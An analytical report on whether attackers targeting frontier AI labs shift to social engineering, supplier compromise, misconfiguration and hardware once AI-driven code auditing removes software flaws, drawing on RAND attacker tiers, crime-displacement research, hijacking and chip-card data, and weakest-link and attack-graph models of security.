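# Whether attackers move to people, suppliers, configuration and hardware as AI hardens code

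## The question and the ways into an AI lab

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold files and know-how that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. These companies can now defend themselves with AI models that read source code, find security flaws and propose fixes. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) says that the company uses its model Claude on its own code and finds it "extremely effective", though this is a vendor's assessment of its own product. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes how several AI agents review each proposed change to the code. He advises other security teams to ask "what would we run if scanning were nearly free?"

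Suppose scanning becomes nearly free, and a lab has AI audit all the code it can read and its engineers fix the flaws it finds. A group that had planned to steal the lab's model weights through one of those flaws can no longer get in that way. It might call an employee and pose as the help desk, tamper with a software package that the lab downloads, look for a storage server that someone forgot to secure, or pay a technician to plug in a device. It might also try another lab, wait, or give up.

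In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an optimistic essay for the trade magazine CSO, the security writer Bruce Schneier imagines AI that leaves software with almost no flaws to find. He still predicts that attackers "will attack the non-software parts of the system, such as the users". He considers this modest progress because it pushes attacks "up the stack", away from the code. The prediction and the claim of progress are both plausible, but people often treat the prediction as if it refuted the claim.

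### What a lab protects, and five routes to it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from a US research organization, concentrates on them because a thief who has the weights avoids nearly all the expense of developing the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that time cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because copying out terabytes of data takes time and leaves traces.

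*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the most valuable training methods, by contrast, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They are in code and documents but also in researchers' heads, which a code audit can't cover. The security of customer data, meaning the questions and files that people send to a model, depends much more on the lab's own software. Clinton says one rule Anthropic tests for is that "user A can never read user B's data", and a single programming error could break it.

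Attackers can reach these assets through software flaws, people, suppliers, configuration or hardware. RAND collected hundreds of real cases, and one for each route is enough here.

Attackers first got into LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. An audit of LastPass's own code would not have found the flaw, for which the program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

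Attackers can get in through people without finding a flaw in the code. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by sending targeted deceptive messages, and used similar deception to get past the second login check. A lab's suppliers are everyone whose code, equipment or services it uses. Attackers once targeted PyTorch, a software library used in much AI research, by replacing a component of its prerelease version with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

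Configuration covers the settings that control who can access what. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave wider permissions than intended. Hardware covers devices, chips and the rooms that house them. RAND's simplest example is a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of the connected machine.

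In real operations, attackers combine these ways in. At LastPass, the intruder used the flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes, captured the employee's password, and continued the attack with it. Clinton's list of threats to Anthropic is also mixed, with poisoned software from suppliers and hijacked AI agents alongside ordinary flaws in applications.

### Attacker tiers and security levels

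The routes open to an attacker depend on who the attacker is. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five tiers, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by what they can spend on a single operation. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A lab at SL3, for example, can likely thwart attackers up to OC3.

| Tier | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
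|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with few resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
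| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can hold off criminals and most insiders but not a determined state. RAND judged SL5, the top level, unachievable in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that current best practice still falls short of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out what SL5 would require.

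RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. RAND does not sort them by whether they need a software flaw, but by this report's count eight clearly do and the other 30, or 79 percent, do not. Of the eight, four are ways of exploiting flaws to run unauthorized code, two involve flaws in the system that controls access, one involves flaws in machine-learning software, and one uses crafted prompts to make a model execute code. Even the count of eight overstates what a lab could prevent by auditing its own code, because most of RAND's examples concern other companies' products, such as iPhones and network equipment.

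The border is blurry. Widening a small foothold into a large one is counted among the 30, but intruders often do it by exploiting a flaw. The share of techniques also doesn't measure the share of attacks, because the list gives "military takeover" and phishing one line each, regardless of how often they happen.

RAND's feasibility scores are therefore more informative than the count. Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation from each tier was to succeed with each technique. Each point spans 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. The selection below covers all five routes.

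| Route | Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Known flaw, fix not yet installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws | Individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| People | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| People | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | Outside code built into the lab's code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
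| Configuration | Wrong settings or unenforced policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hardware | Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available, and social engineering is deceiving a person into giving access or running an attacker's code. For a crime syndicate, 13 of the 38 techniques score 4 or 5. Nine of those would remain if the audit had been perfect and had also covered every vendor's products, which would rule out the techniques that rely on a software flaw. For amateurs, three techniques reach a score of 3, and two would remain under the same assumption: social engineering and the use of passwords or keys that someone left exposed.

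These scores assume a victim with the ordinary defenses of an average technology company, so a lab at SL3 should do better. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it achieves a real step toward the weights, even though the theft itself may be several steps away. And the experts disagreed most about physical, supplier and human techniques, which are the ones that matter once the code is hardened. Still, the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which lists 44 techniques for stealing training methods, had similar findings. Its experts thought social engineering, exposed credentials, misconfiguration and compromised software suppliers were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these exploit defenders' failures and require little skill. They worried most about human intelligence, including bribery, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely.

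### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists use the term displacement for a shift by attackers to another method, target, place or time after one has become harder. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide that the criminologist Rob Guerette wrote for police, distinguishes five types, all of which apply to a lab. The thwarted group may change its method, from an exploit (code or input that turns a flaw into access) to a phone call. It may change its target and go after a different lab, or change the place and look for a copy of the same weights in another data center. It may change the time and wait for the next release of new code. Or it may change the offense and demand a ransom for customer data instead of stealing a model.

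Some lists add a sixth type, in which new offenders take over from those who gave up. Guerette's guide classes this as replacement because no offender has moved. The distinction is somewhat useful to a lab because a rival agency that arrives after the first one quits would probably have come anyway, so its arrival isn't evidence against the hardening.

Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement. It occurs when new defences also reduce attacks on targets, or by methods, that they don't cover. A police project against shop burglary may reduce shoplifting too, because thieves overestimate how far the new measures reach or decide that the whole area is no longer worth the trouble. An attacker who cannot tell which of a lab's systems the AI has audited might likewise overestimate how many it has covered, or give up on the lab altogether.

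Neither displacement nor diffusion is automatic. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarizes a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention. The review found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where researchers looked for it and diffusion in 27 percent. Researchers surely missed some displacement, because offenders can move to places or crimes for which no data exist. There is also reason to expect more displacement at an AI lab, because career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for another way, and an intelligence agency is about as committed as an offender can be. Offenders also generally switch to methods they already know, and an intelligence agency has specialists in most of the methods on RAND's list.

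### Three claims that people run together

Attackers will probably try other routes as AI hardens code. That doesn't mean they will succeed as often as before, or that the hardening was wasted. In the policing guide's example, a project removes 100 crimes from one area and 50 reappear next door. The project worked despite this large displacement, because the town still has 50 fewer crimes.

The waste is complete only if the new route is about as cheap, quick and quiet as the old one for every attacker who matters. That varies by tier. Bribery scores a 4 for a syndicate and a 1 for a lone professional with $10,000, so an audit that left only bribery would stop the professional. But the audit also leaves social engineering, on which the same professional scores a 4.

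Each burglary prevented reduces the total harm, but a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so stopping some attempts may not prevent the loss. Suppose each attempt on a lab has an independent 20 percent chance of success. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If hardening halves the chance per attempt to 10 percent, that probability falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. This is a real gain, but the probability falls by much less than half, and the gain shrinks further with more attempts. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets.

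Two views of security lead to different expectations about hardening code. On the weakest-link view, a system is only as secure as its easiest route of attack. Hardening the code therefore helps only if flaws in it were the easiest way in, and only until exploiting them becomes as hard as using the next easiest route. On the defense-in-depth view, an attacker must get through several layers to reach the goal, and each layer is a chance to stop or notice the intrusion. Hardening the code then helps even if the other routes stay as they were, because a thief who gets in with a stolen password may still need to exploit a flaw in the code to go further.

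RAND warns that investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another", but it also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The two positions are compatible because some routes into a lab bypass its layers and others run through them. A thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server avoids every layer, while one who steals a password that opens only a laptop still has to get through most of them.

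## What happened when aircraft, streets and payment cards were hardened

### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

Aircraft hijackings worldwide averaged more than 16 a quarter before 1973. That January, US airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors, airports elsewhere soon followed, and hijackings fell at once. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites an estimate by the economist William Landes, who worked mainly with US cases. Without the screening, and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level, he estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

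Landes counted only hijackings, so his estimate doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead. To find out, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. They tested six policies, including the detectors, the fortification of US embassies and the Reagan administration's "get tough" measures of the 1980s.

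They combined two statistical methods. Intervention analysis tests whether the average number of attacks shifted at the date of a new policy. Vector autoregression predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, so it can pick up links between them. With only two types of attack and one quarter of memory, the combined model would look like this:

hijackings = a + b × last quarter's hijackings + c × last quarter's kidnappings + d × detectors + chance

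kidnappings = e + f × last quarter's hijackings + g × last quarter's kidnappings + h × detectors + chance

"Detectors" is 0 in every quarter before January 1973 and 1 from then on. A negative d with a positive h suggests displacement, and negative values for both suggest diffusion of benefits. The eventual change can be larger than the immediate one, because part of each quarter's change carries over into the next. If d were −6, b were 0.25 and c were zero, hijackings would settle at 8 fewer a quarter (6 ÷ 0.75).

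Enders and Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and sieges. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft, and 7 more assassinations per quarter. An earlier analysis of hijackings alone estimated a drop of almost 11 per quarter, so the exact numbers depend on the model.

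Embassies showed a similar pattern. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected compounds. This shift was harmful because attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, as Enders and Sandler (2001) point out in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*.

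Threats and incidents involving diplomats declined along with hijackings once the detectors were in place, perhaps because threats against airliners had become less believable. Economists call types of attack that fall together complements, and types that replace each other substitutes. The get-tough policy, which consisted of two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect. Attacks rose for a few months after the raid because, according to Sandler, terrorists brought forward attacks they had planned for later.

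Enders has described the switch away from hijacking as one-for-one. Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents. A review of five studies of airport security in the 1970s found a similar pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports the review's results as about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total. But four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they are hardly independent tests.

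It is also doubtful that would-be hijackers switched to kidnapping one for one. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that a hijacker who forces a US flight to Cuba to seek asylum counts as a transnational terrorist in the data. A kidnapping would not get that person to Cuba. So some of the hijackings that the detectors stopped probably had no replacement, and some of the new kidnappings were probably carried out by groups with separate reasons. Several other measures against hijacking took effect in the same weeks of 1973, and Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects.

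Dugan and colleagues separated hijackers by motive and estimated that the measures of early 1973 cut the rate of new attempts by about 63 percent among hijackers without terrorist aims and about 47 percent among terrorists. Only the first figure is statistically significant, and they conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. Their data are too weak to support that conclusion, because they had only 123 terrorist hijackings to compare with 700 others, and the gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, as they partly concede.

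Hijackers also found ways past the detectors. They replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of liquid they said was flammable, and hijackings increased again between 1978 and 1981. Others could learn each successful trick from news reports. This reduced the original gain, but it isn't displacement to another route, since the hijackers still boarded aircraft.

The general pattern has nonetheless held up in later work. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reviewed the research since 2001 and again found that many counterterrorism policies backfire, partly because they shift attacks elsewhere.

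### Burglary and other ordinary crime

Protection against ordinary crime has a better record. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations and found that displacement and diffusion were about equally common. The evaluators checked for these side effects 572 times in all, because many looked for several kinds. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by kind.

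| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Almost half of the checks looked for crime moving to another place, and these were the only type in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other 300 checks, evaluators found displacement in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. The headline figures are therefore evenly balanced only because they include the checks on place. An AI lab's main worry is a change of method, which evaluators looked for only 49 times.

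To measure displacement between places, researchers typically compare the area with the new protection, a buffer zone around it, and a control area that indicates what would have happened anyway. They express crime in the first two as a share of crime in the control area, then divide the change in the buffer zone's share by the change in the protected area's share. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 100 in the protected area and rise from 100 to 130 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 1,000. The result is (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.10 − 0.20), or −0.3, which means that displacement to the buffer zone offset 30 percent of the gain. A result below −1 would mean that displacement was larger than the gain. If crime has fallen in the protected area, a positive result means that the buffer zone benefited as well.

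Thirteen of the 102 evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime displaced. When crime moved in these, the increase in nearby areas was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the projects still reduced crime overall. This is probably the most reassuring finding in the literature on displacement, but it covers only crime that moved to another place.

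Measuring crime in a buffer zone cannot detect burglars who stay in the same area and change technique. If gates close off the alley behind a row of houses and burglars start to break in at the front, the police still record burglaries at the same addresses. An evaluator would have to check how the burglars got in each time. A lab could similarly miss a change of method if it counted only attempts to exploit its software and took a decline to mean that the attackers had gone.

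Missed cases of displacement can't explain every finding of no displacement, though. Banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, and crime at the machines fell with no evidence that the robbers had switched to robbing banks or to other kinds of robbery. New identity checks greatly reduced check fraud in Sweden, and researchers there also looked for a shift to other crimes and found none. In both cases, researchers looked for a change in the type of crime, which measuring crime in a buffer zone would have missed.

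### Chip cards

Payment card fraud is a closer comparison to computer attacks, because the thieves are professionals and much of their work is technical. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a thief cannot reuse data copied from one payment to make another at a chip terminal. But the chip offers no protection online or over the phone, where the buyer gives only the card number.

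In the United States chips spread quickly between 2015 and 2016. The Federal Reserve (2018), the US central bank, published figures for both years.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Fraud with counterfeit cards | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fraudulent card payments | 63.5 million | 71.4 million |
| Fraudulent payments per 10,000, debit cards | 4.3 | 4.6 |
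| Fraudulent payments per 10,000, credit cards | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by 13 percent in a single year, although about three-quarters of in-person spending still did not use a chip. Over the same year, the number of fraudulent payments of all kinds rose by 12 percent. Counterfeiting was the largest kind of card fraud by value in 2015, but the fraudulent use of account numbers overtook it in 2016, according to slides from the Federal Reserve (2018). Because the total number of fraudulent payments rose while counterfeiting fell, other kinds of fraud very probably grew, and purchases without the card are the obvious candidate. The change in rank alone would not show this growth, since it could have resulted from the fall in counterfeiting.

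Card fraud was rising fast before chips became common and, if anything, rose more slowly afterward, which is evidence against the view that chips only moved fraud online. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) puts fraudulent credit and debit card payments at 27.7 million in 2012 and 59.1 million in 2015, when chips were still rare, an increase of about 29 percent a year. The comparison with the later figures is rough because the two sets don't match exactly. Americans were also paying by card more often. The fraud rate for credit cards did not change, and the rate for debit cards rose only slightly.

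Thieves probably made up for some of the lost counterfeiting with remote purchases, but part of the increase in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway. One year of figures isn't enough to tell how much of the increase each explains. The figures also don't cover the period after most shops and cards had chips, when thieves would have had a stronger reason to change their methods.

### Who moves and who gives up

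Terrorists in the 1970s seem to have replaced most of the attacks that they lost, while ordinary offenders often replaced none. Part of the difference lies in how much each of them wanted the result. Dugan and colleagues express a rational offender's choice in a formula, in which a crime becomes more likely if

p × benefits > (1 − p) × costs

where p is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. If the benefits of success and the costs of failure are equal, the offender needs a better than even chance. If the prize is worth 99 times what failure would cost, any chance above 1 percent is enough. New security lowers p for one method. A casual shoplifter who stands to gain a few dollars may then have no method left that is worth the risk. A group that cares enormously about its goal may still have several, including some that it had passed over because they were less promising.

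The alternative also has to serve the same purpose. Kidnappers, like hijackers, can demand ransom and the release of prisoners, and they attract news coverage. In Enders and Sandler's model, a terrorist group divides its resources so that the last dollar spent on each kind of attack brings the same expected gain. When hijacking becomes harder, its gain per dollar falls, and the group moves money and people to kidnapping until the gains are equal again. In this model, taking away a group's money or recruits reduces every kind of attack, whereas guarding one kind of target shifts the group toward others.

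Even highly motivated offenders need time to find new targets or learn new techniques, so crime falls for a while. That is a benefit, even though a count taken several years later would not show it. Organizations have an advantage over individuals because they can recruit someone who already has the skills.

Card thieves hardly needed to learn anything to switch to remote fraud. In 2015, before chips were common, remote purchases made up 17 percent of legitimate card payments by number but 45 percent of fraudulent ones, according to the Federal Reserve's slides. Remote fraud was already a large criminal business, with buyers and sellers of stolen card numbers. By contrast, robbing a bank would have been a quite different and more dangerous crime for people who stole from cash machines.

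An opportunistic criminal who scans the internet for easy openings and finds one at an AI lab resembles the shoplifter. If AI code auditing has closed the opening, this criminal will probably try another company or give up, either of which leaves the lab better off. Ransomware gangs and other crime syndicates are more like the card thieves. They have several ways to make money and aren't particularly attached to one victim, so they may turn to deceiving the lab's employees, but only while the lab remains a better prospect than other companies.

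A state agency that wants the weights of one particular model most resembles the terrorist organizations. No other victim has what it wants, and it already has specialists in the other methods. When better code stops one of its attempts, it will probably try another method nearly every time.

Two differences make the comparison less gloomy for the lab. First, terrorists who could no longer hijack aircraft could still attack millions of unguarded people, more than any government could protect. A model's weights sit on a limited number of machines, which a limited number of employees can reach. Second, an agency may need to keep the theft secret, unlike terrorists who wanted publicity. If so, a failed bribe is a serious setback, because the employee may report it and put the whole lab on guard.

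## Weakest-link and layered models of security, 1983 to 2026

The weakest-link view fits a house with three doors side by side, where an intruder needs to get through only one, while defense in depth fits a house where the doors stand one behind another and the intruder must get through them all. Most models of security combine these two arrangements, and the same improvement to an organization's software can be worthless in one and valuable in the other.

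### How separate efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked how much protection a community gets when its members each decide how much to contribute. He imagined a circular island whose residents each build a stretch of dike. As Kovenock and Roberson explain the metaphor, whoever builds the lowest stretch sets the level of defense for the whole island. Efforts can also combine in other ways. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual contributions and X is the protection that everyone receives, then

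weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …)

total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + …

best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian illustrated the three cases with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders (total effort). If the wall's height varies, its lowest point matters (weakest link). If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters (best shot).

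Many real systems fall somewhere between weakest link and total effort. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, describes them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the total-effort model, while giving the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and the rest 0 produces the weakest-link model. With weights such as 1, 0.5 and 0.25, ordered from the smallest contribution to the largest, the weakest part matters most but improvements elsewhere still help.

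Varian applied the three cases to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works, pays cᵢ per unit of effort, and chooses the effort xᵢ that maximizes

P(X) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P(X) is the probability that the system works. Under total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else takes advantage of it. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for all, since nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. A larger group is likelier to include both someone very diligent and someone very careless. Varian therefore finds that extra people make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so, which is bad news for a company that worries about deception of its employees.

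Varian also considers an attacker, whose effort y works against the defender's effort x, so that the outcome depends on x − y. The defender pays c per unit of effort to protect something worth v, and the attacker pays d per unit for a prize worth w. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If c/v is larger, the defender has to put in as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. Cheap tools for finding flaws lower c, but they also lower d if attackers can use them.

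Some attackers do not care which victim they get. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) added a "weakest-target" case, in which the attacker compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves the others unharmed. A spammer who needs other people's computers behaves roughly like this. To be safe, a potential victim only has to be slightly better protected than the worst. In most versions of the game, the players spend more on protection than would be best for the group, because each tries to stay just above the minimum. Hardening works here by diverting the attacker to another target, which would not work against a thief who wants one particular company's files.

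### Parallel routes

Weakest-link models can also be described from the side of an attacker who has several routes to the same goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed drawing the attacker's options as a tree, with the goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching below. If the branches are alternatives, reaching the goal costs as much as the cheapest branch, but if the attacker must complete all of them, it costs their sum.

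In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes hiring thugs to threaten someone, which costs $60,000.

The same arithmetic applies to an organization with three parallel routes. Let an attack through code cost 40, through people 60 and through suppliers 90, in arbitrary units that combine money, time and risk. The cheapest attack costs

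min(40, 60, 90) = 40

If the organization hardens its code until an attack through it costs 200, the cheapest attack costs

min(200, 60, 90) = 60

Only the first 20 of the 160 units added to the code raised the cost of the cheapest attack, and more code hardening would not raise it further. If attacking through people had cost 30 at the start, the cheapest attack would have cost 30 both before and after the hardening.

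A gain of 20 may still be worth having. An attacker who can afford 50 now has to give up, and one who can afford 100 pays 50 percent more than before. Hardening that does nothing today can also become valuable later. If the organization raises the cost of attacking through people to 200 but leaves code at 40, it gains nothing. If it hardens both, the cheapest attack is through suppliers, at 90. The two improvements are worth 20 and 0 separately but 50 together. A test of code hardening alone would therefore understate its value to an organization that later fixes its other routes.

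The example has only one attacker, but costs differ between attackers. Schneier points out that bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, while organized criminals may accept the risk of prison. In the table below, three attackers have the same costs for attacking code and suppliers but different costs for deceiving people.

| Attacker | Code | People | Suppliers | Cheapest route before | Cheapest route with code at 200 |
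|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original attacker | 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Skilled at deception | 40 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Doesn't speak the employees' language | 40 | 150 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

The same code hardening gains 20 against the first attacker, nothing against the second and 50 against the third. The weakest link therefore depends on the attacker as well as the organization. An organization that faces all three attackers benefits from hardening its code, even though this doesn't protect it against the second.

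### Layers

Many intrusions take several steps, as the one at LastPass did. Suppose an attacker must first get in, through people at a cost of 30 or through code at a cost of 40, and then gain wider access, through another flaw in the code at a cost of 50 or a misconfiguration at a cost of 80. The table gives the total cost of each of the four combinations before and after the organization raises both code costs to 200.

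| Entry | Wider access | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Code | 80 | 230 |
| People | Misconfiguration | 110 | 110 |
| Code | Code | 90 | 400 |
| Code | Misconfiguration | 120 | 280 |

The cheapest attack rises from 80 to 110. The attacker still gets in through people, at a cost of 30, but can no longer use a cheap flaw for the next step. Someone who applied the weakest-link view only to entry would have called the code hardening useless.

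All of the gain comes from the second step, so the organization would get the full 30 by hardening only its internal code. If it hardened only the code that outsiders can reach, the attacker would still go through people and then code, at the same cost of 80. Organizations naturally tend to fix their most exposed software first, and they would have good reason to if code were the attacker's cheapest way in.

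Each layer is itself still a weakest-link system. If misconfiguration had cost 50 or less at the start, the attacker would have lost nothing. For the same reason, raising the cost of the internal code beyond 80 makes no further difference.

*Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, formalized Schneier's attack trees and showed that different questions need different rules. To find the cheapest attack, the analyst adds up the costs of the steps in each attack and takes the lowest total. To find the least skill an attacker needs, the analyst finds the skill required by the hardest step in each attack and takes the lowest of these. Suppose that entry requires a skill of 90 and that code hardening raises the skill needed for the second step from 50 to 80. An attacker skilled enough to get in can still finish, so the hardening excludes nobody on grounds of skill, though everyone may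 need more time and money. Within an attack, money therefore follows Hirshleifer's total-effort rule and skill follows the best-shot rule.

### Attack graphs and a fixed budget

Both examples treat the hardening as free. Suppose instead that, in the parallel case, each unit of budget adds one unit to the cost of one route. The defender has then already spent 40 + 60 + 90 = 190. Spreading those 190 units evenly would make every route cost about 63. That is slightly better than spending another 160 on code and nothing more on people and suppliers, which leaves the cheapest route at 60.

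Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, studied this kind of choice with an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow is a move from one state to another. An attack is a path along the arrows, and the attacker collects a reward at each point on the way. The defender divides a fixed budget among the arrows. If an arrow receives a budget d, the attacker pays d/w to use it, where w is its attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. The researchers compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. They measure the attacker's incentive by the return on attack:

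return on attack = total reward along the path ÷ total cost along the path

When only one point has value to the attacker, the best defense is to spend the whole budget on a minimum cut. A cut is a set of arrows that includes at least one arrow from every path to that point, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest total attack surface. The defender divides the budget among the arrows in the minimum cut in proportion to their attack surfaces.

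For example, suppose attackers can enter through code (surface 3) or people (surface 1), and both paths then follow a single arrow to the database (surface 2). The two entry arrows form a cut with a total surface of 4. Spending a budget of 8 on them, 6 on code and 2 on people, makes every attack cost 2. The database arrow is a cut with a surface of only 2. Spending the same budget there makes every attack cost 4, so the best plan is to leave both entrances undefended.

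That plan is a perimeter defense around the prize, with no layers. It is optimal here because each extra unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, assumes instead that the cost of a single defense rises steeply as it approaches the best achievable. In his example, a modest number of medium-strength defenses is the best use of the budget.

Barth and colleagues find that defending two layers is best when the first layer also holds something worth stealing. In their simplified data center, attackers must go through a front-end web server to reach a database. The database is worth more, but the web server has the larger attack surface. The best defense spends half the budget protecting each, which limits the return on attack to 1. Spending the whole budget on the web server raises the return to 5. Spending it all on the database lets attackers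 take the web server at no cost, so their return is unbounded.

These results can be reproduced with a reward of 1 and a surface of 9 for the web server, a reward of 9 and a surface of 1 for the database, and a budget of 18.

| Where the budget goes | Web server only: cost, return | Web server and database: cost, return |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 1, return 1 | 10, return 1 |
| All on the database | 0, unbounded return | 18, return 0.56 |
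| All on the web server | 2, return 0.5 | 2, return 5 |

Barth and colleagues call the database-only defense "disastrous", but that verdict depends heavily on the choice of measure. The attacker's return on attack is unbounded, but the reward is only 1 out of a possible 10. If attackers care about profit, meaning reward minus cost, they make 1 from the web server and would lose 8 by going on to the database. If the whole defense were on the web server instead, they would make 8. Barth and colleagues also give an example in which a defense designed to limit profit fails badly when measured by return on attack.

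The data-center example proves that guarding only the most valuable item lets an attacker take the others unopposed, but not that a defender should always spread the budget. If the web server held nothing of value, the minimum cut would again be the database arrow, and guarding only the database would be the best defense. An AI lab that cares about its customers' data as well as its model weights is closer to the case with two rewards.

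### When the defender does not know the weakest link

Defenders know fairly well what their own defenses cost but can only guess what each attack would cost an attacker, so they cannot simply find the cheapest attack and raise its cost. Böhme and Moore (2010) built this uncertainty into a model they call the iterated weakest link. In each round the defender decides which threats to protect against, and the attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable. The defender sees what happened and can respond in the next round.

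It can be rational for a defender to wait for an attack before fixing anything. Suppose only one of ten possible weaknesses is cheap enough for anyone to exploit, and the defender can't tell which. Each fix costs 5 and a successful attack costs the defender 20. Fixing all ten weaknesses costs 50, while waiting for the attack and then fixing the weakness it used costs 25.

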